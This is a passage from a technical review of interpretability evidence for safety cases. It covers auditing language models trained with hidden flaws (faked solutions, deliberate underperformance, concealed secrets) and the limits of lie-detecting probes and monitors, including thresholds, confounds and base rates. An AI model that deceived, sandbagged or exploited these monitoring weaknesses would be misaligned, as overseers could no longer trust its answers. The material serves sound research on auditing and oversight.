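| From example conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points |

An additional tool can make an investigator less successful. One of the internal tools pushed the target's activations toward honesty, and the target then often admitted to faults it did not have. The investigator spent its time on these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

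Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. On one version of the model, the investigator detected scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight when autoencoder features about governance and regulation guided its questions. However, it detected the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two tools that had no access to the model's internals. In another case, the hidden behaviour was faking solutions to programming problems. The autoencoder produced a closely related feature, about the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator did not make the connection.

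A catch rate therefore depends on both the method and its user. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the benchmark appeared, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same features. Even if the company's engineers found every planted flaw, a certifier could not assume that a different team with the same software would.

Internal tools have produced better results when the auditor knows roughly what to look for. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three odd objectives in each of two language models, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The method subtracts the part of the activations that features from a set of reference models can account for, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the remainder. In all six runs, the feature for the planted objective ranked first. But the ranking compared conversations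 in which the model pursued the objective with conversations in which it did not. An auditor who can assemble those two sets already knows roughly what the problem is, so this is closer to confirming a suspicion than to discovering a flaw.

Seth and Sankarapu also cite a study in which probes detected 95–99% of strategically deceptive answers and flagged only 1% of honest ones. This success, too, involved a named concept and labelled examples. The probes' practical value depends on how rare deception is. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers will include 100 deceptive ones. A probe would flag about 97 of those and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the answers it flags would be deceptive.

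### Tools that read the question and miss the decision

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) investigated why internal tools so often add nothing. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule. In one scenario, the model receives ten fields describing a car, such as its colour and year, and decides whether to buy it, but the rule uses only one to four of those fields. An investigator sees ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of a tool, and has to predict 90 others.

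For models that had not been trained to explain themselves, the investigator was right 75.0% of the time without any tool. Two gradient-based methods raised this to 77.9% and 79.7%. Accuracy was 74.9% with sparse autoencoders and 74.6% with the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words.

The investigator could also ask the model for its reasons. When Zhong and colleagues had trained the model to explain its rule truthfully, asking gave 81.8% accuracy, better than any internal tool. When they had trained it to give a false explanation, accuracy fell to 73.1%. They point out that many evaluations do not check whether questioning alone would have worked, and so may credit interpretability for results that came from good questioning.

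They then examined what made each tool's scores vary. For the better of the two gradient methods, 56% of the variation was explained by whether a field was part of the rule, and 3% by which field it was. For the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%. The logit lens scores evidently reflected what the question mentioned, such as a colour, rather than whether the colour affected the decision.

Zhong and colleagues did not test CAVs or probes, but the same distinction probably applies to them. Network dissection and probes use only activations, like the logit lens, while TCAV also uses a gradient, like the two successful methods. This is some reason, though not a strong one, to prefer a TCAV score to a probe as evidence that a concept matters. The sparse-autoencoder tool also used gradients, to choose which features to show, and it did not help. A gain of three to five percentage points is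 also small for such a simple setting.

### Why planted flaws may not resemble natural ones

Deliberately training a flaw into a model can leave traces that a natural flaw would not. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

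They then applied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, the oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time. The average was 16.3% for models that had instead learned the quirk by imitating another quirky model's ordinary answers. It was 10.8% for models trained with the most realistic of the seven methods, which mixed the quirk into the data for one of the model's normal training stages. So for the same quirk at about the same strength, the average identification rate differed by a factor of almost four depending on how the model learned the quirk.

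Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training data did not consistently make planted flaws harder to find. The earlier suspicion was that such flaws are easy to find because the training data contains nothing else. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four. The models had about a billion parameters and the quirks were trivial, so the numbers may not carry over. But the results make it difficult to trust a catch rate from flaws that were all planted in one way.

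Planting can also bias the result in the other direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training on the secret rule had damaged them. Their general conversation scored only 85.7% as well as the original model's, and the naturalness of their written reasoning only 46.7%. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 with a gentler method, which shows the model pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens then became better at finding the rule, and it improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. The damage may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results in *Pando*. This is a correlation, not a demonstrated cause, but it is a good reason to check that a planted detector is otherwise as competent as the real one.

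Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that had arisen by itself, rather than planting it, and then edited the prompt to find its cause. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. The code called its two parameters "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused the error.

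This gave them thousands of edits with known effects. They showed another language model a conversation and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in plain language had all helped to find planted quirks in earlier work, but none of them improved these predictions. The result was the same for both models under study and for predictors from three companies.

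Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A planted quirk tends to show up in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can succeed just by looking for anomalies. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt and does not stand out. Both the cause and the behaviour usually appeared in the tools' output, but the plain-language tool's output explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

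The comparison has two limits. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The researchers also kept only behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt, and interpretability may be more useful where no such cause exists. Still, a reliance on pavement would be a natural flaw of this type. Pavement is in nearly every picture, so it will not look out of place, and the detector's activations will reflect it whether or not the detector relies on it.

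Even the use of such tools to generate ideas is less well established than it may seem. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the plain-language tool had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. In all four, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

### Removing a concept from the network

A planted-answer test evaluates the interpretability method. To learn about its own detector, the company can change the detector and see what happens to its answers.

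Probes alone are not sufficient evidence. Ravichander and colleagues extended their experiment on tense to whether a sentence's subject and object are singular or plural. When they trained the networks' word vectors from scratch, probes again did about equally well whether or not the task needed the property. They also built artificial datasets and controlled how the property related to the right answer, from pure noise to a complete alternative explanation for it. This is a planted-answer test for probes in which the task is known not to need the property, and a probe's high accuracy does not distinguish that case from one in which the task does need it.

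*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a network uses a property. It removes the property from the network's activations and measures how the behaviour changes, on the assumption that a network will do worse without information it uses. The experimenters tested BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They removed information such as each word's part of speech and passed the altered activations on to the layer that predicts the word. They found that a high probing score did not mean that BERT used the property for its predictions.

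For a single direction, the removal is simple. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the "leg" direction, the altered activations are

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The dot product measures how far $h$ extends along $v$, and the subtraction sets this length to zero. A linear probe that reads only this direction can no longer tell pictures with legs from pictures without them. Other directions may still carry the information, so the analyst has to train a new probe and, if it succeeds, remove its direction as well.

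Removing a direction rarely affects only one concept. Suppose the company's "leg" and "pavement" directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because its photographs of legs show so much pavement. Removing "leg" then also weakens the signal along the "pavement" direction to 1 − 0.6², or 64% of its original strength. If the detector starts to miss people, the cause could be the loss of the "leg" signal or the weaker "pavement" signal.

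A common control is to remove random directions and see whether this does as much harm as removing "leg". The company should do this to check whether the network is sensitive to losing just any direction, preferably using directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along "leg". But this control does not solve the problem of overlap, because in a layer with 512 activations, removing a random direction weakens the pavement signal by only about 0.2% on average, compared with 36% for "leg".

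To separate the two concepts, the company can remove the part of the "leg" direction that is perpendicular to the "pavement" direction, which leaves the pavement signal intact, and then repeat the test with the two directions swapped. Suppose the detector normally misses 2% of pedestrians and the results are as follows (all figures are invented).

| Removed from the activations | Pedestrians missed |
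|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| Random directions | 2% |
| The whole "leg" direction | 12% |
| The part of "leg" not shared with "pavement" | 3% |
| The part of "pavement" not shared with "leg" | 11% |

With only the first three rows, the company would have reported that its detector uses legs. The last two rows suggest that it mostly uses pavement. The test is imperfect because each partial removal leaves 36% of the signal for its target concept, and the test can separate "leg" only from concepts the company has thought of. If the harm came from losing information about shoes, all the rows could look different for reasons nobody would guess.

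As another control, the company could remove the "leg" direction, then give the later layers a label for whether each picture shows legs and retrain them briefly to use it. If the detector recovers, it had been missing the information about legs. If it does not, the removal must have damaged something else.

The equivalent test for network dissection removes individual units. An engineer sets the units labelled "leg" to zero, counts the missed pedestrians, and compares that count with the count after removing equally active units that have other labels. This test has the same problem of overlap. Unit 137 in the earlier example was active on three times as much pavement as leg, so switching it off would remove some of the network's response to both, whatever its label.

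The altered activations may also be unlike any the network produced in training. A detector might then fail only because the activations are unfamiliar, and we would learn little from the failure about what it normally relies on. Setting a unit to its average value instead of zero reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

How much a company can claim therefore depends on which of these tests it has done.

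| Result | What the company can claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds "leg" | The layer holds information that goes with legs | The detector may never use it |
| Removing "leg" causes misses, and removing random directions does not | The detector uses something along this direction | The direction may partly represent pavement |
| Removing the part of "leg" not shared with "pavement" still causes misses | The detector uses something that goes with legs, other than pavement | It may be shoes or another unlisted property |
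| The analysis caught pavement in all the planted detectors and finds none in the real one | The real detector probably has no reliance of the planted kind | A natural reliance may leave different traces |

The claim that pavement plays no part remains the hardest to support. If removing the "pavement" direction causes no misses, the detector may have a second mechanism that takes over, or the direction may have been wrong. The company can instead edit the input, as Karvonen and colleagues did, by painting road surface over the pavement in pictures of pedestrians and counting how many the detector misses. Clumsy editing could itself cause some misses, so the company should also repaint the pavement as pavement for comparison. If the detector misses markedly more pedestrians on the painted road than on the repainted pavement, the company has found a fault without needing to know where in the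 network it lies.

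## Whether findings repeat, and whether they hold on new data

A certifier can test the company's report on "leg" and "pavement" by asking the analyst to repeat the analysis, and then asking a second laboratory to run it with its own photographs. Concept-level findings often fail this test. Matching answers would not prove the finding, because two laboratories can make the same mistake.

### Running the same analysis twice

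A CAV separates concept pictures from random ones, so each new draw of random pictures produces a slightly different direction. If the concept pictures stay the same, the variance of the CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures, so using ten times as many cuts the variance to about a tenth. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved this for several ways of computing a CAV in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, and found the same pattern in experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models.

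In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same even when they estimated the CAV more precisely. They attribute this mainly to pictures for which the directional derivative is close to zero. The score uses only the sign of each derivative, and for these pictures a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign.

As an invented example, suppose the derivative for any one picture varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 when 30 random pictures are used, and 0.01 when 3,000 are used. A picture with a true derivative of 0.2 gets the wrong sign in about 2% of runs with 30 random pictures and practically never with 3,000. A picture with a true derivative of 0.01 gets the wrong sign in 46% of runs with 30 and 16% with 3,000. All the pictures in a run share one CAV, so the signs of borderline pictures can flip together, and adding more pictures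 of pedestrians does not average out these flips.

This is a problem for subclaim 2. If the detector ignores pavement, most pictures are borderline for "pavement", so the score the company most needs is likely to be its least stable.

Averaging the score over several runs makes it more stable, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this by dividing 2,000 random pictures among different numbers of runs. For a stable score, they recommend many runs with a modest number of random pictures each. An engineer who needs a stable direction, for example to correct a bias in the network, should instead use as many random pictures as possible in each run.

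The company should also report an interval, but one based only on repeated runs is too narrow, because every run uses the same photographs of legs and a second laboratory would use its own. Suppose, with the same invented figures as for random concepts, that the standard deviation is 0.1 between runs and 0.03 between sets of concept pictures. With 30 runs, the 95% interval for the average is about ±0.04 if it covers only the variation between runs, and ±0.07 if it also covers the choice of leg photographs. More runs with the same leg photographs can't bring the wider interval below about ±0.06.

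### Directions that pick up noise

A direction can be stable and still not match the concept. A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates the two sets of pictures, and it can do this partly by cancelling out noise unrelated to the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) showed that this pulls the CAV away from the concept.

To see how, imagine a layer with two activations. Legs raise the first by 1 and leave the second alone, so the true concept direction is $d = (1, 0)$. Both activations also vary with the brightness of the picture, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best way to separate the pictures is to use the second activation to correct the first for brightness:

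$$\Sigma^{-1} d \propto (1, -0.8), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This direction is good for detecting legs, but it points 39 degrees away from the true one. Suppose the pedestrian score does not depend on the first activation and falls as the second one rises. Legs then have no effect on the score, but the score's derivative along the classifier's direction is positive for every picture. The TCAV score for "leg" is therefore 1 in every well-estimated run.

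Pahde and colleagues propose a simpler "pattern-based CAV", which is the average activation for pictures with the concept minus the average for pictures without it. In the example, it gives (1, 0). They also tested it on real networks, using pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept, such as photographs of skin with and without an added timestamp. In every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, on three sets of pictures, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction than the classifier's CAV, although the classifier was better at telling the pictures apart.

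The improvement matters most when an engineer uses the direction to change the model. When Pahde and colleagues used CAVs to make VGG16 unlearn its reliance on the timestamp, the share of a saliency map's weight that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based CAV, and to 54% at best with classifier-based CAVs. Neither kind of CAV made much difference in two other networks.

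Studies disagree somewhat about how much the choice of method matters. Wenkmann and Garreau found that different methods gave very similar CAVs, but they were studying stability and had no known direction to compare with. They also recommend the difference of averages because it is faster and at least as stable for the same computing budget. The company therefore has two good reasons to use it, but it would not separate legs from pavement. If pictures with legs contain more pavement on average, the difference will include pavement too. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future research.

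### Other layers and other positions

Analysts usually report results for only some of a network's layers. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether the choice of layer matters, using Elements, a set of artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes in which they controlled what defined each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. Inaccurate CAVs do not obviously explain the reversal, since the classifiers for shapes were right on more than 93% of test pictures at every layer.

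To measure how common this is, they used a score that is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases. But in 23% and 14% of cases the score was 0.5 or lower, which means that the influence had the opposite direction in at least a quarter of the layers. An analyst who reports only one layer could easily report a direction that most layers don't show.

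Nicolson and colleagues also argue mathematically that scores from different layers should not be expected to agree. A CAV in an earlier layer has an exact counterpart in a later one only if the function between the two layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats with the CAV as its period. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs from different layers represent different aspects of a concept, so each layer's score comes from a different test.

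A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the pictures. When the concept pictures showed stripes only on the left, the resulting CAV represented "stripes on the left". This CAV scored high for a class defined by striped triangles on the left, while the one for stripes on the right often did no better than a random direction. This could be a serious problem for the pedestrian detector, because in pictures from a car's camera, people on a pavement are mostly near the edges, and people who have stepped into the road are nearer the middle. A "leg" CAV from the company's photographs might therefore represent "leg near the edge of the picture", and a high score would be little evidence of how the detector treats a person in front of the car.

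An analyst can check whether a CAV depends on position by reshaping it into the layer's original grid and calculating its length at each position. If the length varies a lot across the grid, the CAV depends on position. Flipping some of the concept pictures can reduce this dependence, but in Nicolson and colleagues' skin-cancer example, the CAV for one concept, dark borders, remained lopsided afterwards.

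### Concepts that travel together

Nicolson and colleagues call two concepts entangled when the CAV for one also responds to the other. They trained networks on versions of Elements that differed only in how "red" and "triangle" were related. When colours and shapes were independent, the two CAVs had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs were slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

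Even the mild version was enough to change the TCAV scores. The class "striped triangles" depends on stripes and shape, but "red" also received a high score. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues infer that it probably did not use colour. This is plausible, but perfect accuracy shows only that the network did not need red. If only triangles are red, a network might still use red as extra evidence for a triangle, and the score cannot distinguish that from an entangled CAV. The company would face the same ambiguity if "pavement" scored high.

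Nicolson and colleagues' skin-cancer example shows why consistent scores are not proof. They rejected two sets of TCAV scores even though the sets looked much the same, many scores agreed across layers, and irregular signs counted towards cancer, as a doctor would expect. The first set came from classifiers for medical signs that used random comparison pictures and were too inaccurate, getting only 50–65% of new pictures right. The second set used comparison pictures known to lack the sign, which raised accuracy to 60–75%. But CAVs for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the ones most similar to each other, apparently because they shared the same comparison pictures.

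### A different set of concept pictures

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, did roughly what the certifier's second laboratory would do. They explained one scene-recognition network twice, using two sets of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal, both from Broden, the collection used for network dissection.

Network dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different labels when it used ADE20k than when it used Pascal. It labelled one unit a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. Some disagreement is unavoidable because a method can assign only the labels in its set, and some of the scores were barely above the 0.04 cut-off. But a label that depends this much on the set is a poor basis for a claim about the network.

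For TCAV, they compared the two directions for each of 32 concepts and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. In a layer with 512 activations, the similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the two versions of a concept were hardly more alike than two random directions. Each version still detected its concept well in its own pictures. The kind of noise Pahde and colleagues describe may explain part of the difference, and different directions can sometimes produce similar scores.

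Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted a simple model that predicts the network's answers from the concepts in a picture. Its explanation of "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when they used one set of pictures, and a plaything and a road when they used the other. They suspect the explanations differ because some concepts are more common in one set than in the other. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures, and only the Pascal explanation for "corn field" included a dog.

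They recommend concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible for describing how the network behaves on such data, but it would mislead the company. The company's training photographs nearly all show people on pavements, so concept pictures that match them would make the "leg" finding more repeatable without separating legs from pavement.

### How many concepts a reader can use

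A safety case needs a long list of concepts, because anything missing from the list goes untested. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people struggle with long lists. They showed 125 online participants pictures with explanations made of either 8, 16 or 32 concepts or example pictures. Participants ticked the concepts they could see and then guessed which of four answers the network had given.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct guesses |
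|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | (no such task) | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

When asked how many concepts they preferred, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues take 32 as an upper limit, but the limit is soft because it rests mostly on preferences, and participants guessed no worse with 32 concepts than with 16. They also knew little about machine learning, and a professional assessor might tolerate more concepts. Concepts of any number helped people predict the network's answer barely better than example pictures did, which is more troubling. A company could test hundreds of concepts by computer and show the certifier only the most important ones, as long as it also supplies the full list.

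### Probes that detect lies

The most thorough tests of probes concern lying by language models. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's activations for the same factual statements after telling it to be honest and after telling it to be dishonest. Seth and Sankarapu report that these probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 in realistic scenarios. AUROC is the probability that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The catch rate of 95–99% with 1% false alarms also comes from this study.

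Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to repeat the work but could match the published catch rate only by following the released code where it appeared to depart from the described method. The code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens (pieces of words), although the probe judges each answer by the average of those scores. When they corrected this, the catch rate at 1% false alarms fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so the probe may still rank answers as well as first reported. But anyone who had cited the original catch rate in a safety case would have had to withdraw it.

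Cooney and colleagues then tested detectors on new models and new kinds of lie, refitting each detector for every model. First, they instructed 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they could answer correctly. Detection was better in more capable models. Second, they trained 13 models to keep a secret. For example, some treated the user as a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender, and others deliberately did badly at mathematics. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

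| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe's AUROC also fell, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, so it probably failed partly because its threshold, set on ordinary answers, was wrong for these models. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

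When a model has learned to say something false, it is hard to confirm whether the model believes it or only repeats it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven earlier families of trained models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Some test results may therefore understate or overstate how well lie detectors work. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful as one auditing tool among several.

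### What the probes were tracking

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the reason such probes fail. They had three language models play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. At first, the false answers came with the character's instructions and the true ones with ordinary instructions, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. They then put both answers after the character's instructions.

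In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets, and the probe compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. A probe for truth should score the correct answer higher, while a probe for obedience should score the wrong one higher. The table gives the AUROC of four probes for Llama 3.3 70B.

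| Probe's training data | Different instructions | Same instructions | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest answers, paired by context | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, including questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

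The first three probes evidently tracked obedience to a large extent. In their training data, honest answers usually also complied with what the model had learned to do, just as legs usually appear with pavement in the company's photographs.

The role-play results depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when acting as an ordinary assistant. Cooney and colleagues count it as a lie only if the model believes the opposite of what it says, and they note that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. By their definition, a probe that doesn't flag the flat-earther could be correct. The test with brackets is harder to dismiss because it involves no role.

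### One lie in 10,000 answers

In the earlier example with one lie in 1,000 answers, about 9% of a probe's alarms were right. If only one answer in 10,000 is a lie, a probe that catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers does far worse. The probability that a flagged answer is a lie is then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

or about 1%. In a million answers, the probe catches 95 of the 100 lies and also flags 9,999 honest answers. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, finding those 95 lies takes about 840 hours. That may be worth paying for, since reading all million answers would take about a hundred times as long.

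The number of alarms is nearly worthless as evidence that a model does not lie. A completely honest model would produce about 10,000 alarms, give or take 100 by chance, and the model that lies 100 times would produce about 10,094. A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would hide the difference.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 31,500 honest answers with no false alarms. Those answers would have to resemble the ones the model gives in use.

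### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The last probe in the table above is the best evidence that careful data can help. To train it, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, which broke the link between truth and obedience. The probe's perfect score in the test with brackets is unsurprising, because they designed the training data for that purpose. Its result on role-play is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no role-played characters. Its AUROC on role-play never fell below 0.90 across three models.

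Variety alone seems less effective. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. This suggests that a few hundred photographs of legs on bare roads, and of pavements without people, would help the company more than thousands of extra street scenes.

Even after checking for known confusions, a certifier would need to test findings on conditions it had kept out of the analysis altogether, because those checks can miss a confusion that matters. On one model, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions almost perfectly, then scored 0.17 on role-play with the same instructions.

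The case for fixed protocols is more indirect. Barez and colleagues describe a growing demand for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and could prove false. A company that chooses its layers, photographs and thresholds in advance also has fewer chances to select a favourable result. But a written protocol would not have prevented the lie detector's threshold problem, because the description was sound but the code didn't match it. Cooney and colleagues found the problem because the code was public. A certifier should therefore ask for the code and the photographs as well as the protocol. Developers can also deliberately make explanation tools give misleading results, which is a reason to have an independent laboratory repeat the work.

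For the pedestrian detector, such a laboratory could fit the "leg" classifier on daytime pictures from five cities and test it on daytime and night-time pictures from a sixth. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the classifier is right on 93% of the daytime pictures but only 60% of the night-time ones, the company can't make any claim about legs at night, even if the TCAV score is stable.

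## Safety arguments that use concept evidence, and what experts make of them

Some researchers have written safety arguments that use explanations of a neural network as evidence. These are worked examples, not submissions to a regulator, but they state their claims clearly enough for a reader to look for the weak step. That step is usually the inference from a concept's name to what the network does with that concept.

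### Justifying the explanation itself

A company that offers explanations as evidence has to show that they are fit for the purpose. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable argument for this. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and three further claims support it:

- The method is right: it gives the kind of explanation that the context calls for, and it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model really does.
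- The context is right: the explanation reaches the people who need it, when and where they need it.
- The format is right: those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second network turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians normally work in the same order, so they can inspect the map alongside each diagnosis. Ward and Habli treat the structure of the system as the explanation, so they consider the explanation faithful by definition. They accept that nobody has interpreted either network.

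The argument depends mostly on faithfulness, which here covers only the order of the steps. The second network might base its diagnosis on a feature of the map that no clinician would consider, such as ragged edges that the first network produces for one brand of scanner. A clinician would then find nothing wrong with the map but still misunderstand the diagnosis. Ward and Habli are more cautious about methods that explain a finished model from outside. They cite work showing that even explanations that closely match a model can mislead users, partly because several explanations can match it equally well.

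The pattern also does not establish that a system is safe. If the pedestrian-detector company satisfied all three claims, it would have shown that people can understand its detector, but the detector might still miss somebody in a rain cape.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, connected explanations to a safety requirement. Their network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. The prediction is required to be timely because doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while removing it too late raises the patient's risk of pneumonia. The argument that the network meets this requirement follows the stages of development, and explanations support three of its claims.

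| Claim | Evidence from explanations |
|---|---|
| The training respected the safety requirement | For one patient, 3 of the 15 most harmful training examples were patients whose tube had to go back in, so the researchers left such patients out |
| The network relies on clinically valid factors | Sedation, oxygen supply and three ventilator readings or settings mattered most; age, gender and ethnicity hardly mattered |
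| The network is robust | For one patient, at least 5 of the 25 inputs had to change before the prediction flipped |

The first method estimates the influence of training examples, the second scores the input variables, and the third searches for small input changes that reverse the answer. None of the three is concept-level. Jia and colleagues mention TCAV only as a suggestion for medical images, with clinicians defining the concepts. Their own inputs already had names, such as heart rate, so "sedation" in their results means the sedation score in the patient's record. The company has a harder case to make because it can't be this certain what "leg" means.

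The second claim is the most important because it is the only one about what the network learned in general. It depends on the ranking of the variables matching what clinicians expect. But Jia and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole dataset, so ethnicity could matter a lot for a small group of patients and still score close to zero. The evidence for robustness covers a single patient, and they mark that part of the argument as unfinished. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves, and that clinical trials will often be necessary.

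Jia and colleagues could also have used logistic regression, a simple model that people can usually read directly and that would have needed less explaining. It reached an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.923 for the network. They chose the network for its performance and explained it afterwards. They want a safety case to record the reasons for such a choice.

### A classifier that has to go through concepts

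Much of the difficulty with subclaim 2, that the detector recognises people by their body parts and not by the pavement, comes from concepts that nobody listed. A concept bottleneck model seems to avoid this. Its first part predicts named concepts, and its second part computes the answer from those predictions alone. If the company rebuilt its detector with "leg", "arm" and "head" as the only concepts, the second part would receive only predictions of those three, so it could not use pavement, handbags or lamp posts.

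In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) present what they believe is the first safety argument built around a concept-based model. The model classifies traffic signs for a car that drives itself on motorways. When the system detects a roadwork sign, it asks the driver to take over, so missing one is dangerous.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues wanted to narrow what safety engineers call the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and the specification from which engineers build it. An ordinary classifier's specification of a roadwork sign is little more than a set of labelled pictures. The researchers instead described the sign as a white triangle with a red border and a construction-site symbol. They described all 43 kinds of sign in a standard German collection this way, using 43 concepts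 in five groups (main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol).

The description gave the engineers more to test. An ordinary classifier must find a set share of the roadwork signs, and a set share of its "roadwork" answers must be right. With the bottleneck, the engineers could add four requirements, one for each of the sign's concepts, on how often the model recognises that concept. The concepts support four claims in the overall argument, whose structure comes from earlier work by Burton and Herd. The last column of the table gives what seems to be the most serious doubt about each claim.

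| Claim | What the concepts add | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers the range of inputs | A written description of every kind of sign | It describes clean signs, not faded or half-hidden ones |
| The design suits the task | A middle layer that engineers can read | The part that fills this layer is still opaque |
| Tests show that the model meets its requirements | Separate targets for colour, border, shape and symbol | The model may infer one concept from another |
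| The system catches faults in use | Rules that flag impossible combinations, such as two shapes | A wrong answer can be a possible combination |

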